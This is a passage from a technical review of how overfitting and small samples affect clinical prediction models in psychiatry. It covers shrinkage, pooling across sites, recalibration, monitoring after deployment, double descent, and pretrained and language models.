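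The formula's weak point is R², which the builder has to guess. *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse* is a protocol for a model of depression relapse in primary care. The researchers found no earlier relapse model that reported an R², so they assumed 15% of the maximum, which gave 0.0945 for a relapse rate of 20%. With that value, the formula requires about 90 patients per parameter, including 18 who relapse. A higher guess would have allowed more predictors but increased the risk of overfitting.

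For strong models, the formula's sample size is too small even if the guess is right. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, builders may need to increase it by 20% at an AUC of 0.80 and double it at 0.90. The formula is also designed to give an acceptable slope only on average. This is a particular problem for models with few predictors, because the formula gives smaller sample sizes for them and slopes vary widely in small samples. In simulations with an AUC of 0.70 and an outcome rate of 10%, samples chosen to give an average slope of 0.9 produced a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 about 80% of the time with 20 predictors, but only 54% of the time with four. Raising the 54% to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients.

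Random forests and neural networks have no comparable sample-size formula, so builders have to estimate the size they need by simulation. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, describe a program that generates artificial patients resembling the target population, fits the chosen type of model to samples of different sizes, and tests each model on further artificial patients. It finds the smallest sample size at which at least 80% of the models perform acceptably. When they compared published methods on three example problems, machine-learning models needed, on average, five to ten times as much data as logistic regression.

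The methods gave widely different results, though. For a logistic regression with ten predictors and the same target calibration slope, one simulation program gave a sample size of 3,510 patients and another gave 940. Shamsutdinova and colleagues call their program's estimates comparable to the other's, but the difference is large for a team planning recruitment. Shamsutdinova's team also notes that most methods don't account for missing data, which *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) addresses.

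### Shrinking the coefficients

A builder who cannot recruit more patients can make the model less responsive to those it has. Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients, β, that minimise the error in the training data. Penalised regression minimises the error plus a penalty that grows with the coefficients:

- Ridge: error + (λ/2) × Σβ²
- Lasso: error + λ × Σ|β|
- Elastic net: error + λ × [α × Σ|β| + ((1 − α)/2) × Σβ²]

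λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of lasso and ridge penalties in the elastic net. Builders first put all the predictors on the same scale, because otherwise the penalty would depend on whether they measured age in months or years.

Suppose three standardised predictors are uncorrelated and the error is half the mean squared error. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the penalties change the coefficients as follows.

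| Predictor | No penalty | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Illness duration | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Left-handedness | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Ridge divides every coefficient by 1.2, so smaller coefficients shrink by less and none reaches zero. The lasso moves each coefficient 0.2 closer to zero, whatever its size. This removes handedness from the model, but it also removes two-thirds of the effect of illness duration. If that effect was real, the lasso has introduced bias in exchange for lower variance. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

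Builders usually choose λ by cross-validation. Uniform shrinkage, the correction described earlier, is a simpler method. The builder multiplies all the coefficients of an ordinary regression by one number, such as the calibration slope from a bootstrap, and then re-estimates the intercept so that the average predicted risk still matches the outcome rate.

Small samples need shrinkage most, but they also give the poorest estimates of how much to apply. In simulations, van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues found that shrinkage improved calibration on average but often worked poorly in individual datasets, especially those that needed it most (*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance*, 2020).

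Riley, Ensor and colleagues explain part of the reason, and the approximation S = 1 − p/LR illustrates it. Suppose a model with 20 parameters would have an LR of 60 in a typical sample, so its coefficients should be multiplied by 0.67. A team whose sample makes the predictors look better might get an LR of 80 and multiply by 0.75. A team whose sample makes them look worse might get 40 and multiply by 0.50. The team with the most exaggerated coefficients therefore shrinks them least.

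Experiments with real and simulated patients suggest that penalties help, but only modestly. Fusar-Poli and colleagues drew random samples of 500 patients, which would have contained about 15 cases of psychosis from which to estimate 18 parameters. Unpenalised models built on these samples had a c-index of about 0.67 in the validation patients, compared with 0.69 for the lasso and 0.70 for ridge. The same predictors gave 0.79 with the full data. Penalties therefore recovered at most a quarter of the c-index lost by using small samples.

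In the simulations in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, uniform shrinkage helped only slightly when the model had six predictors and the sample size was chosen to give an average calibration slope of 0.9. It raised the chance of an acceptable slope from 60% to 65%. Shrinkage helped more in models with more predictors. With ten, it cut the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope from 2,460 to about 2,000. The paper recommends calculating the sample size as if there would be no shrinkage, then shrinking anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

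The estimated penalty can be unstable even when a dataset meets the minimum size, so *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* recommends using the bootstrap to measure how much the penalty varies. Even with penalties, the Yale team's elastic nets did little better than chance in other trials.

Model builders can also use prior knowledge to improve the penalty. Standard ridge applies the same λ to a well-established risk factor and to a speculative blood marker. *Think before you shrink* (2023) examines alternatives, including a ridge regression with a separate penalty for the treatment effect. In a simulation where all predictors were equally strong, so one penalty should have been enough, the extra penalty reduced accuracy only slightly. A separate penalty is therefore a fairly safe option when a builder has good reason to trust some predictors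 more than others.

### Simple models, flexible models and early stopping

Model builders can limit overfitting by choosing a simpler model, such as a regression without interaction terms. If cannabis use matters more in younger patients, this model will miss that pattern, but it also can't mistake noise for an interaction. Tree-based models and neural networks can fit both real and spurious interactions. Fusar-Poli and colleagues cite a systematic review that made 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning methods for clinical prediction and found no evidence that machine learning performed better.

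Regression is not always the better choice, because a simple regression cannot learn a relation that is strongly curved or depends on interactions, however many patients are in the data. But most psychiatric datasets are too small to reveal such patterns reliably. Costa and colleagues suggest that the advanced methods had little advantage in their pregnancy data partly because there were so few predictors. A sensible approach is to fit a penalised regression first and adopt a more flexible model only if it does clearly better in nested cross-validation.

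Early stopping limits overfitting in models that learn in small steps, such as neural networks and gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. The builder checks the model's error on held-out patients during training and stops when the error stops falling.

In a simple regression, stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. Suppose all the coefficients start at zero and each step closes a tenth of the gap between a coefficient and its unpenalised value. With the standardised, unrelated predictors in the table above, ten steps bring each coefficient to 65% of its unpenalised value, so the coefficient for symptom severity is 0.39 instead of 0.60. After 50 steps, each coefficient has reached 99.5% of that value, and there is almost no protection against overfitting left.

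When a builder uses held-out patients' data to decide when to stop training, those data influence the model, so the builder needs other patients to test it. If there are few held-out patients, the stopping point also depends partly on chance.

### Pooling several sites

Combining data from several hospitals provides more patients to train on and reduces the influence of chance patterns at any one hospital. It also makes the training data more varied, since patients and clinical practices differ between hospitals. However, patients at the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 patients from five hospitals provide less information than 1,000 unrelated patients.

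Pooling can also introduce misleading patterns. Suppose one hospital has milder patients, who remit more often, and uses a version of a sleep questionnaire that gives higher scores. In the pooled data, a high sleep score will predict remission because it identifies the hospital. A model that uses this pattern will score better in random cross-validation, since patients from that hospital are in every training set. If the builder holds out one whole hospital at a time, the pattern no longer improves the model's score and usually lowers it.

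Model builders can use leave-one-site-out testing to choose a model as well as to measure its performance. Choosing the penalty strength λ by how well the model predicts at held-out hospitals favours predictors that work in several places. To estimate performance fairly, builders then need nested cross-validation, with a further hospital held out of the tuning. With only four or five hospitals, both the chosen λ and the performance estimate will be imprecise.

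Model builders can also give each hospital its own intercept to account for differences in the outcome rate. Costa and colleagues recommend considering such differences when combining data from several centres.

If predictors work differently in different places, a pooled model learns an average that may not suit any of them. Costa and colleagues suggest that separate models for different regions or populations might solve this. But the 13 countries in their study averaged only about 400 women each, so separate national models would bring back the shortage of patients that pooling relieves.

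### Adjusting a model for a new clinic

The smallest adjustment is to change the intercept. Suppose that 40% of patients remitted where a model was developed but only 20% do at a new hospital, and that the predictors otherwise behave in the same way within each outcome group. The correction to every patient's log-odds is

ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.98

The correction then lowers a predicted chance of 80% to 60%, and one of 40% to 20%. The psychosis risk score described earlier needed almost exactly this correction, because its predictions were too high throughout.

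Changing the intercept requires only a good estimate of the local outcome rate. According to Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 246 patients are enough to estimate a rate of 20% to within five percentage points. That precision would be useless for suicide. If a service records 10 suicides among 1,000 patients, its estimated rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. That range includes the 1% threshold that has been proposed for taking action with people who have harmed themselves.

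If the predictions are also too extreme, the clinic can estimate a calibration slope and multiply the log-odds by it. Estimating the slope takes more data. The 191 patients in the first-episode psychosis study described earlier were too few to show whether the model needed a large correction or none.

Neither adjustment improves how the model ranks patients. If a model ranks patients no better than chance, the correct slope is close to zero, and recalibration will give everyone nearly the same predicted risk. This avoids misleading clinicians but gives them no useful information about individual patients.

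To repair the ranking, a clinic has to re-estimate the coefficients or add predictors. Re-estimating from scratch takes as many patients as developing a new model. The clinic can use fewer if it penalises departures from the original coefficients rather than from zero, so that each coefficient changes only as far as the local data justify. This works well if the original model was sound, but if it was badly overfitted, the penalty preserves its errors.

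In *Emerging opportunities and challenges for clinical prediction models in psychiatry* (2026), Oliver, Beaudry and colleagues are optimistic about moving models between countries. They argue that different national suicide rates do not prevent a model from estimating relative risk, and that recalibrating absolute risks is standard practice across medicine. Their argument is convincing for well-built models whose predictors work similarly in both countries, but less convincing for the many psychiatric models with too few events per variable, because their relative risks are unreliable too.

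### What reporting standards require

Two checklists cover most of these decisions. TRIPOD+AI (2024) lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, whether they used regression or machine learning. They should explain how they determined the sample size, handled missing data, chose predictors and tuned the model, and should report calibration as well as discrimination. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a model, with separate questions for model development and model evaluation.

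In their guidance for mental health research, Costa and colleagues advise builders to make models usable by working with clinicians from the start and choosing predictors that clinicians will have at the time of prediction. They prefer to validate a model on patients from another place or, failing that, from a later period, rather than on a random split of the data.

Psychiatric studies fell short of such standards before the current checklists appeared. Of the 228 studies that Meehan and colleagues reviewed, 19 mentioned events per variable and none used the newer sample-size methods. Only 59 of the 157 regression-based models used shrinkage. Among the 68 models with any calibration test, 36 had a calibration plot and 15 had only a Hosmer-Lemeshow test, whose p-value does not show whether predictions are too high or too extreme. Two of the 308 models had an analysis of whether using them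 would do more good than harm.

Model builders outside psychiatry also neglect sample size, as the systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* found for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. In 2026, Shamsutdinova and colleagues wrote that most published models still came from samples that were too small, despite the new reporting guidelines. Oliver and colleagues see more progress and describe psychiatric research as increasingly producing robust models that others can evaluate openly. Neither group measured how closely recent psychiatric studies follow TRIPOD+AI, and the reviews by Meehan and Costa cover studies published before it, so the checklist's effect on the field is unclear.

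Better reporting lets readers see how many candidate predictors a team tried, but it cannot make an overfitted model accurate. Registering the finished model before the final test, as described earlier, gives stronger protection.

### Monitoring after deployment

Once a clinic starts using a model, it can compare predicted risks with outcomes in each new group of patients. Predictions that are too extreme from the first months suggest that the model is overfitted or poorly matched to the clinic's patients. If predictions start out accurate and gradually get worse, the patients, the treatments or the way staff record information has probably changed.

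Rare outcomes make monitoring slow. Suppose a service sees 1,000 patients a year and the model predicts an average risk of 2%, or 20 events. If that prediction were accurate, chance would still produce 30 or more events in about 2% of years, so 30 would be a reasonable alarm threshold. But if the true risk had risen to 3%, the service would have only about an even chance of reaching that threshold in a given year. Monthly checks would find some problems sooner but raise more false alarms, unless the service set a stricter threshold. For a model that predicts relapse within a year, the first complete results arrive a year after the first predictions.

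A useful model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose it correctly identifies 100 patients who each have a 10% risk of a suicide attempt, and the extra care they receive halves that risk. Five attempts occur instead of ten, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk twofold. A clinic that recalibrated the model on these figures would lower the predictions for patients who still need the extra care, and might then withdraw that care. To avoid this, the clinic has to record who received which care and account for it when recalibrating, which is difficult when clinicians give the most care to the patients they worry about most.

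Regular retraining can also cause overfitting, because each new version can fit the noise in the latest patients' data. A clinic can reduce this risk by keeping the old version running in the background and replacing it only if the new one does better on patients who arrive after the retraining. Oliver and colleagues point to QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk that researchers have repeatedly refined. They contrast it with British guidance on suicide, which strongly recommends against using structured prediction tools.

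## Do large pretrained models escape the problem?

Having more parameters than training examples does not always make a model predict poorly on new data. The image network described earlier had about 1.6 million parameters and only 50,000 training pictures, yet it classified about 86% of new pictures correctly. In the regression with 100 patients, by contrast, error in new patients rose steeply as the number of useless predictors approached the number of patients.

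### Past a perfect fit

With more predictors than patients, a regression can match every training outcome exactly, and infinitely many sets of coefficients will do it. A common choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares. If the outcome is pure noise and the predictors are unrelated, normally distributed and equally spread, the expected error is then

Error in new patients = σ² × (1 + n/(p − n − 1))

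The table extends the earlier one for 100 patients, again in units of σ².

| Irrelevant predictors | Training error | Error in new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.11 |
| 150 | 0 | 3.04 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1.01 |

The error on new patients peaks when the model has as many predictors as patients, then falls as more predictors are added. When some predictors are useful, the error usually falls at the start too, so researchers call the pattern double descent. If a model has 100 predictors and 100 patients, only one set of coefficients fits the noisy outcomes exactly, and those coefficients tend to be very large. With 10,000 predictors, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the set with the smallest coefficients spreads the noise across so many predictors that it hardly affects predictions for new patients.

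An error of 1.01σ² is no achievement, though, because predicting the average for everyone gives σ². Real effects get spread thinly too. If the predictors together add s² to the outcome's variance, the model recovers only about n/p of that signal:

Error in new patients = σ² + s² × (1 − n/p) + σ² × n/(p − n − 1)

Predicting the average gives an error of σ² + s². The model can beat that only if s² is larger than σ², that is, if the predictors account for more than half of the variation in the outcome. Psychiatric predictors rarely seem to do so. Richter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 for current depression severity, which amounts to 36% of the variation, and their forecasts of later severity did worse.

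Many psychiatric datasets are also near the peak. The Yale team, for example, had 217 predictors and 99 to 481 patients per trial. A well-chosen penalty removes most of the peak, which is one reason to use penalised regression for such datasets.

### When fitting noise does no harm

The benign overfitting mentioned earlier, in which a model fits noise harmlessly, can occur if a few predictors with a large spread carry the signal and very many predictors with a small spread absorb the noise.

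Suppose a team has data on 100 patients, with five strong predictors that account for half of the variation in the outcome and 10,000 irrelevant ones. The strong predictors have a standard deviation of 1 and the irrelevant ones about 0.03. The smallest coefficients that fit the data rely mainly on the strong predictors for the signal, because a predictor with a larger spread needs a smaller coefficient to have the same effect. Each irrelevant predictor fits a tiny part of the remaining noise, and together they act like a mild ridge penalty. The model fits its training data perfectly, yet its squared error in new patients is only about 1.06 times the noise variance, almost the same as for an ordinary regression on the five strong predictors alone.

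If the team puts all the predictors on the same scale before fitting the model, as model builders usually do, the advantage disappears. The model then keeps about 1% of each strong predictor's effect, and its error is about 2σ², no better than predicting the average. The overfitting was harmless only because the predictors that mattered had larger scales than the rest.

Similarly, Harutyunyan (2023) writes in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that memorising wrong labels hardly affects new predictions in specific settings but does significant damage in typical deep learning.

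A network trained on completely random labels can still learn something useful if the training pictures are altered during training. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on randomly labelled photographs while cropping, flipping, recolouring and blending them. The networks still matched all the random labels, but only their last layers had fitted those labels, and their output was no better than guessing at the correct ones. The researchers then classified new pictures by comparing the inner layers' activity with their activity for the training pictures, using the correct labels. With ten categories, this was 76% accurate, compared with 12% for a network trained without the alterations and 41% for an untrained one.

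The method worked because a cropped picture of a cat still shows a cat, and because the researchers had correct labels for the last step. It is much harder to say which changes to a symptom questionnaire would leave a diagnosis the same, although shifting brain recordings slightly in time might work. Psychiatric data also have weak signals and few correct labels, so they mostly fail the conditions for harmless overfitting, at least when a network learns only from labelled patients.

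### How pretraining could help

A pretrained network learns from other data before developers use any labelled patients. *Disease Risk Prediction Using Structured EHR Data* describes models pretrained on the histories of millions of patients. Many of them learn to predict the next event in a record, such as a prescription, a test result or an admission, which requires no manual labelling. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 6.7 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre. After pretraining, developers can freeze the network, use it to turn each labelled patient's history into a list of numbers, and fit a simple regression to those numbers.

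In terms of the example with five strong predictors, pretraining might give the few useful patterns a large spread and everything else a small spread. A hundred labelled patients are too few to produce this difference, but millions of unlabelled records might be enough.

The final regression, fitted to the pretrained model's output, can still overfit. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, used a network that produces 1,024 numbers for each patient. A psychiatric trial with 120 remissions would have about 0.12 remissions per number, as few as in the smallest of the Yale team's trials. A regression on that data needs a penalty, and even then it works only if the useful patterns dominate the 1,024 numbers.

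Burkhart and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they come from intensive care. The researchers used 122,251 hospital stays from three American health systems to predict 12 outcomes, including death, low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator. The table shows the average AUC.

| Model | Tested in the same health system | Tested in another health system |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained record model | 0.810 | 0.785 |
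| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.687 |

The pretrained model lost 0.025 when moved to another health system, less than a third of what the regression lost. However, the researchers describe fitting the pretrained model's final regressions to each dataset's own training patients. If they also did so in the transfer tests, only the network moved between health systems, while the boosted trees moved as finished models, which would explain part of the difference. Experts had also converted all the records to one format, and most of the outcomes were objective measurements or treatments. Psychiatric records are less uniform, and their outcomes are less often of these kinds. Models trained on one hospital's data became competitive with the multi-hospital versions after about 3,000 training examples, so pretraining across hospitals helped most where local data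 were scarce.

Language models trained on general text can do a similar job. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* describes replacing medical codes with plain descriptions, which a language model then turned into numbers. This approach performed about as well as a specialised record model across 15 clinical tasks, and significantly better for some tasks in an outside test on the UK Biobank. The advantage may be smaller or absent for data in tables, judging by the title of *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. Both papers concern medicine in general.

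### What pretraining leaves in place

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained network, meaning they continue training it on their own labelled patients. If they adjust all of its weights using a small cohort, they are again fitting millions of parameters to few patients. For example, in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) used dermatologists' annotations to help fine-tune a network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to recognise malignant skin lesions. The models from two training runs each had an AUC of about 0.87 on held-out images from the same collection, but 0.56 and 0.59 on a second collection. The two collections differed in their images and mix of diagnoses, so overfitting is only one possible cause of the drop.

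The pretraining data must also contain relevant information. *Prognostic predictions in psychosis* describes a network that used 229 inputs to predict symptoms and functioning after ten weeks. To limit overfitting, its developers first trained it on 10,000 artificial patients drawn from realistic distributions of the inputs. Artificial patients can stabilize training, but they contain no information about how real symptoms relate to recovery unless someone has built that relation into them. The test group had only 72 real patients, so an accuracy estimate from it would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

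A team can avoid fitting coefficients by describing the task to a language model in a written prompt, but it can still overfit by choosing the prompt that does best on the test patients. With a true accuracy of 70% and 100 test patients, choosing the best of 20 prompts overstates accuracy by at most about 11 percentage points on average, according to the formula from Pintelas and Livieris. The actual figure would be lower because similar prompts give similar answers, but it could easily exceed the real difference between two models. Choosing the cut-off on the test patients also overstates accuracy.

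*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* describes a safer procedure. The researchers first tried prompts without examples on a few entries, and the model confused suicidal language with other signs of distress. They dropped those prompts before using the validation data and switched to one with eight labelled examples. The choice of eight examples could also affect the results, so it too has to be made before the final test.

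Pretraining does not correct unreliable labels either. A model pretrained on clinical records learns to predict what clinicians will write next, including recurring mistakes such as the OCD misdiagnoses described earlier. Noisy test labels also limit its measured accuracy as much as they limit any other model's.

Language models add a further risk, called benchmark contamination, which is that the test data may already be in the model's training text. Developers collect huge amounts of this text from the web, and it may include public psychiatric datasets, such as social media posts labelled for signs of depression. If a model has memorised the labels for 30% of the test cases and is right about 65% of the others, it will score 75.5%. Cross-validation cannot detect this, because the model was trained on the cases before the psychiatric team divided them into folds.

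Researchers can avoid contamination by testing on data that have never been public or that are newer than the model. They also have to keep the data private afterwards. The keyboard study used an institutional version of GPT-4o mini that does not add users' entries to later training data. For health-record models, the equivalent mistake is to pretrain on the test patients' later records, which may contain the outcome. Burkhart and colleagues avoided this by keeping the test patients out of pretraining.

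### Evidence from psychiatric patients

There is little direct evidence on whether pretrained models keep their accuracy with psychiatric patients at other hospitals. Many recent studies use language models to rate current symptoms rather than to predict outcomes. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* notes that the ability of language models to predict clinical outcomes "has rarely been tested".

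One large study from 2026 tested a model across hospitals, although the model is a small network and the researchers describe no pretraining. Tello Ayala and colleagues used health records from 155,552 patients at four hospitals to predict who would drop out of antidepressant treatment. They trained the network on 71,241 patients at Site A, used another 7,916 there to choose the settings and the cut-off, and tested it at the other three hospitals. One version used 256 codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, and another used only the five psychiatric codes among them. Both also used age and some demographic information.

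| Test hospital | Patients | AUC with five psychiatric codes | AUC with all 256 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site B | 55,642 | 0.565 | 0.619 |
| Site C | 12,696 | 0.574 | 0.611 |
| Site D | 8,057 | 0.555 | 0.585 |

The general medical record added some information at every hospital, but the predictions remained weak. An AUC of 0.619 corresponds to a gap of about 0.43 standard deviations between the scores of patients who dropped out and those who stayed. With more than 71,000 training patients, a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. The codes may contain little information about who will stop treatment, and some patients recorded as dropouts may have only moved to another provider. These AUCs alone do not show how much accuracy the model lost outside Site A. The researchers compared the model only with other versions of the same network, so it is unclear whether a simple regression on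 the 256 codes would have done as well.

Language models have done better at measuring symptoms. Chen, Horga and Escola (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, had models score a standard psychiatric rating scale from interview transcripts of 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia. The models had no labelled examples from these patients to overfit. The intraclass correlation between the models' scores and the true ratings was 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement), close to the agreement between human raters. For interviews in languages other than English it was 0.70. Using language models this way could make symptom scores more consistent and so reduce one source of noise in other prediction models. But the scores measure patients' current state and do not show who will develop psychosis.

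*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* (2026) comes closer to a forecast. GPT-5 estimated the severity of post-traumatic stress disorder from interviews, and its estimates correlated at 0.268 with participants' spending on mental healthcare about a year later, accounting for 7% of the variation in spending. The correlation is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but it does not show whether the estimates add anything to a symptom questionnaire or to knowledge of past spending. Newer models may extract more from the same interviews, but only as much as the interviews reveal about the future.

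Suicide prediction from clinical notes is at a similar stage. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, researchers trained deep-learning models to detect and predict self-harm and replicated their results at an institution in another part of the United States. They left external validation across several sites and tests of large language models to future work. In *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models on the notes of American veterans and wrote that the best way to represent such text is still uncertain.

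Pretrained models can offer small gains over other methods in predicting mental health outcomes. *Foundation Models for Wearable Movement Data in Mental Health Research* describes a network that learned to fill in hidden stretches of movement recordings, with up to 90% of a recording hidden. The best pretrained version had an average AUC 2.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative for predicting depression, and 2.0 points higher for antidepressant use. The researchers followed good practice by choosing the pretraining settings on a separate group of 1,000 people, but comparing the best of several versions may still have slightly favoured the pretrained network.

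In older comparisons of models without pretraining, regression was hard to beat. Nickson, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction and diagnosis of depression using machine learning with electronic health records*, reviewed 19 studies and found regression as effective as more complex methods, with an average AUC of around 0.8. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* found that random forests, boosted trees and the lasso ranked patients only modestly better than a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. The researchers suspect that the available variables limit performance and that a substantial improvement would require family history or genetic risk scores. If they are right, a larger network trained on the same records would not help much.
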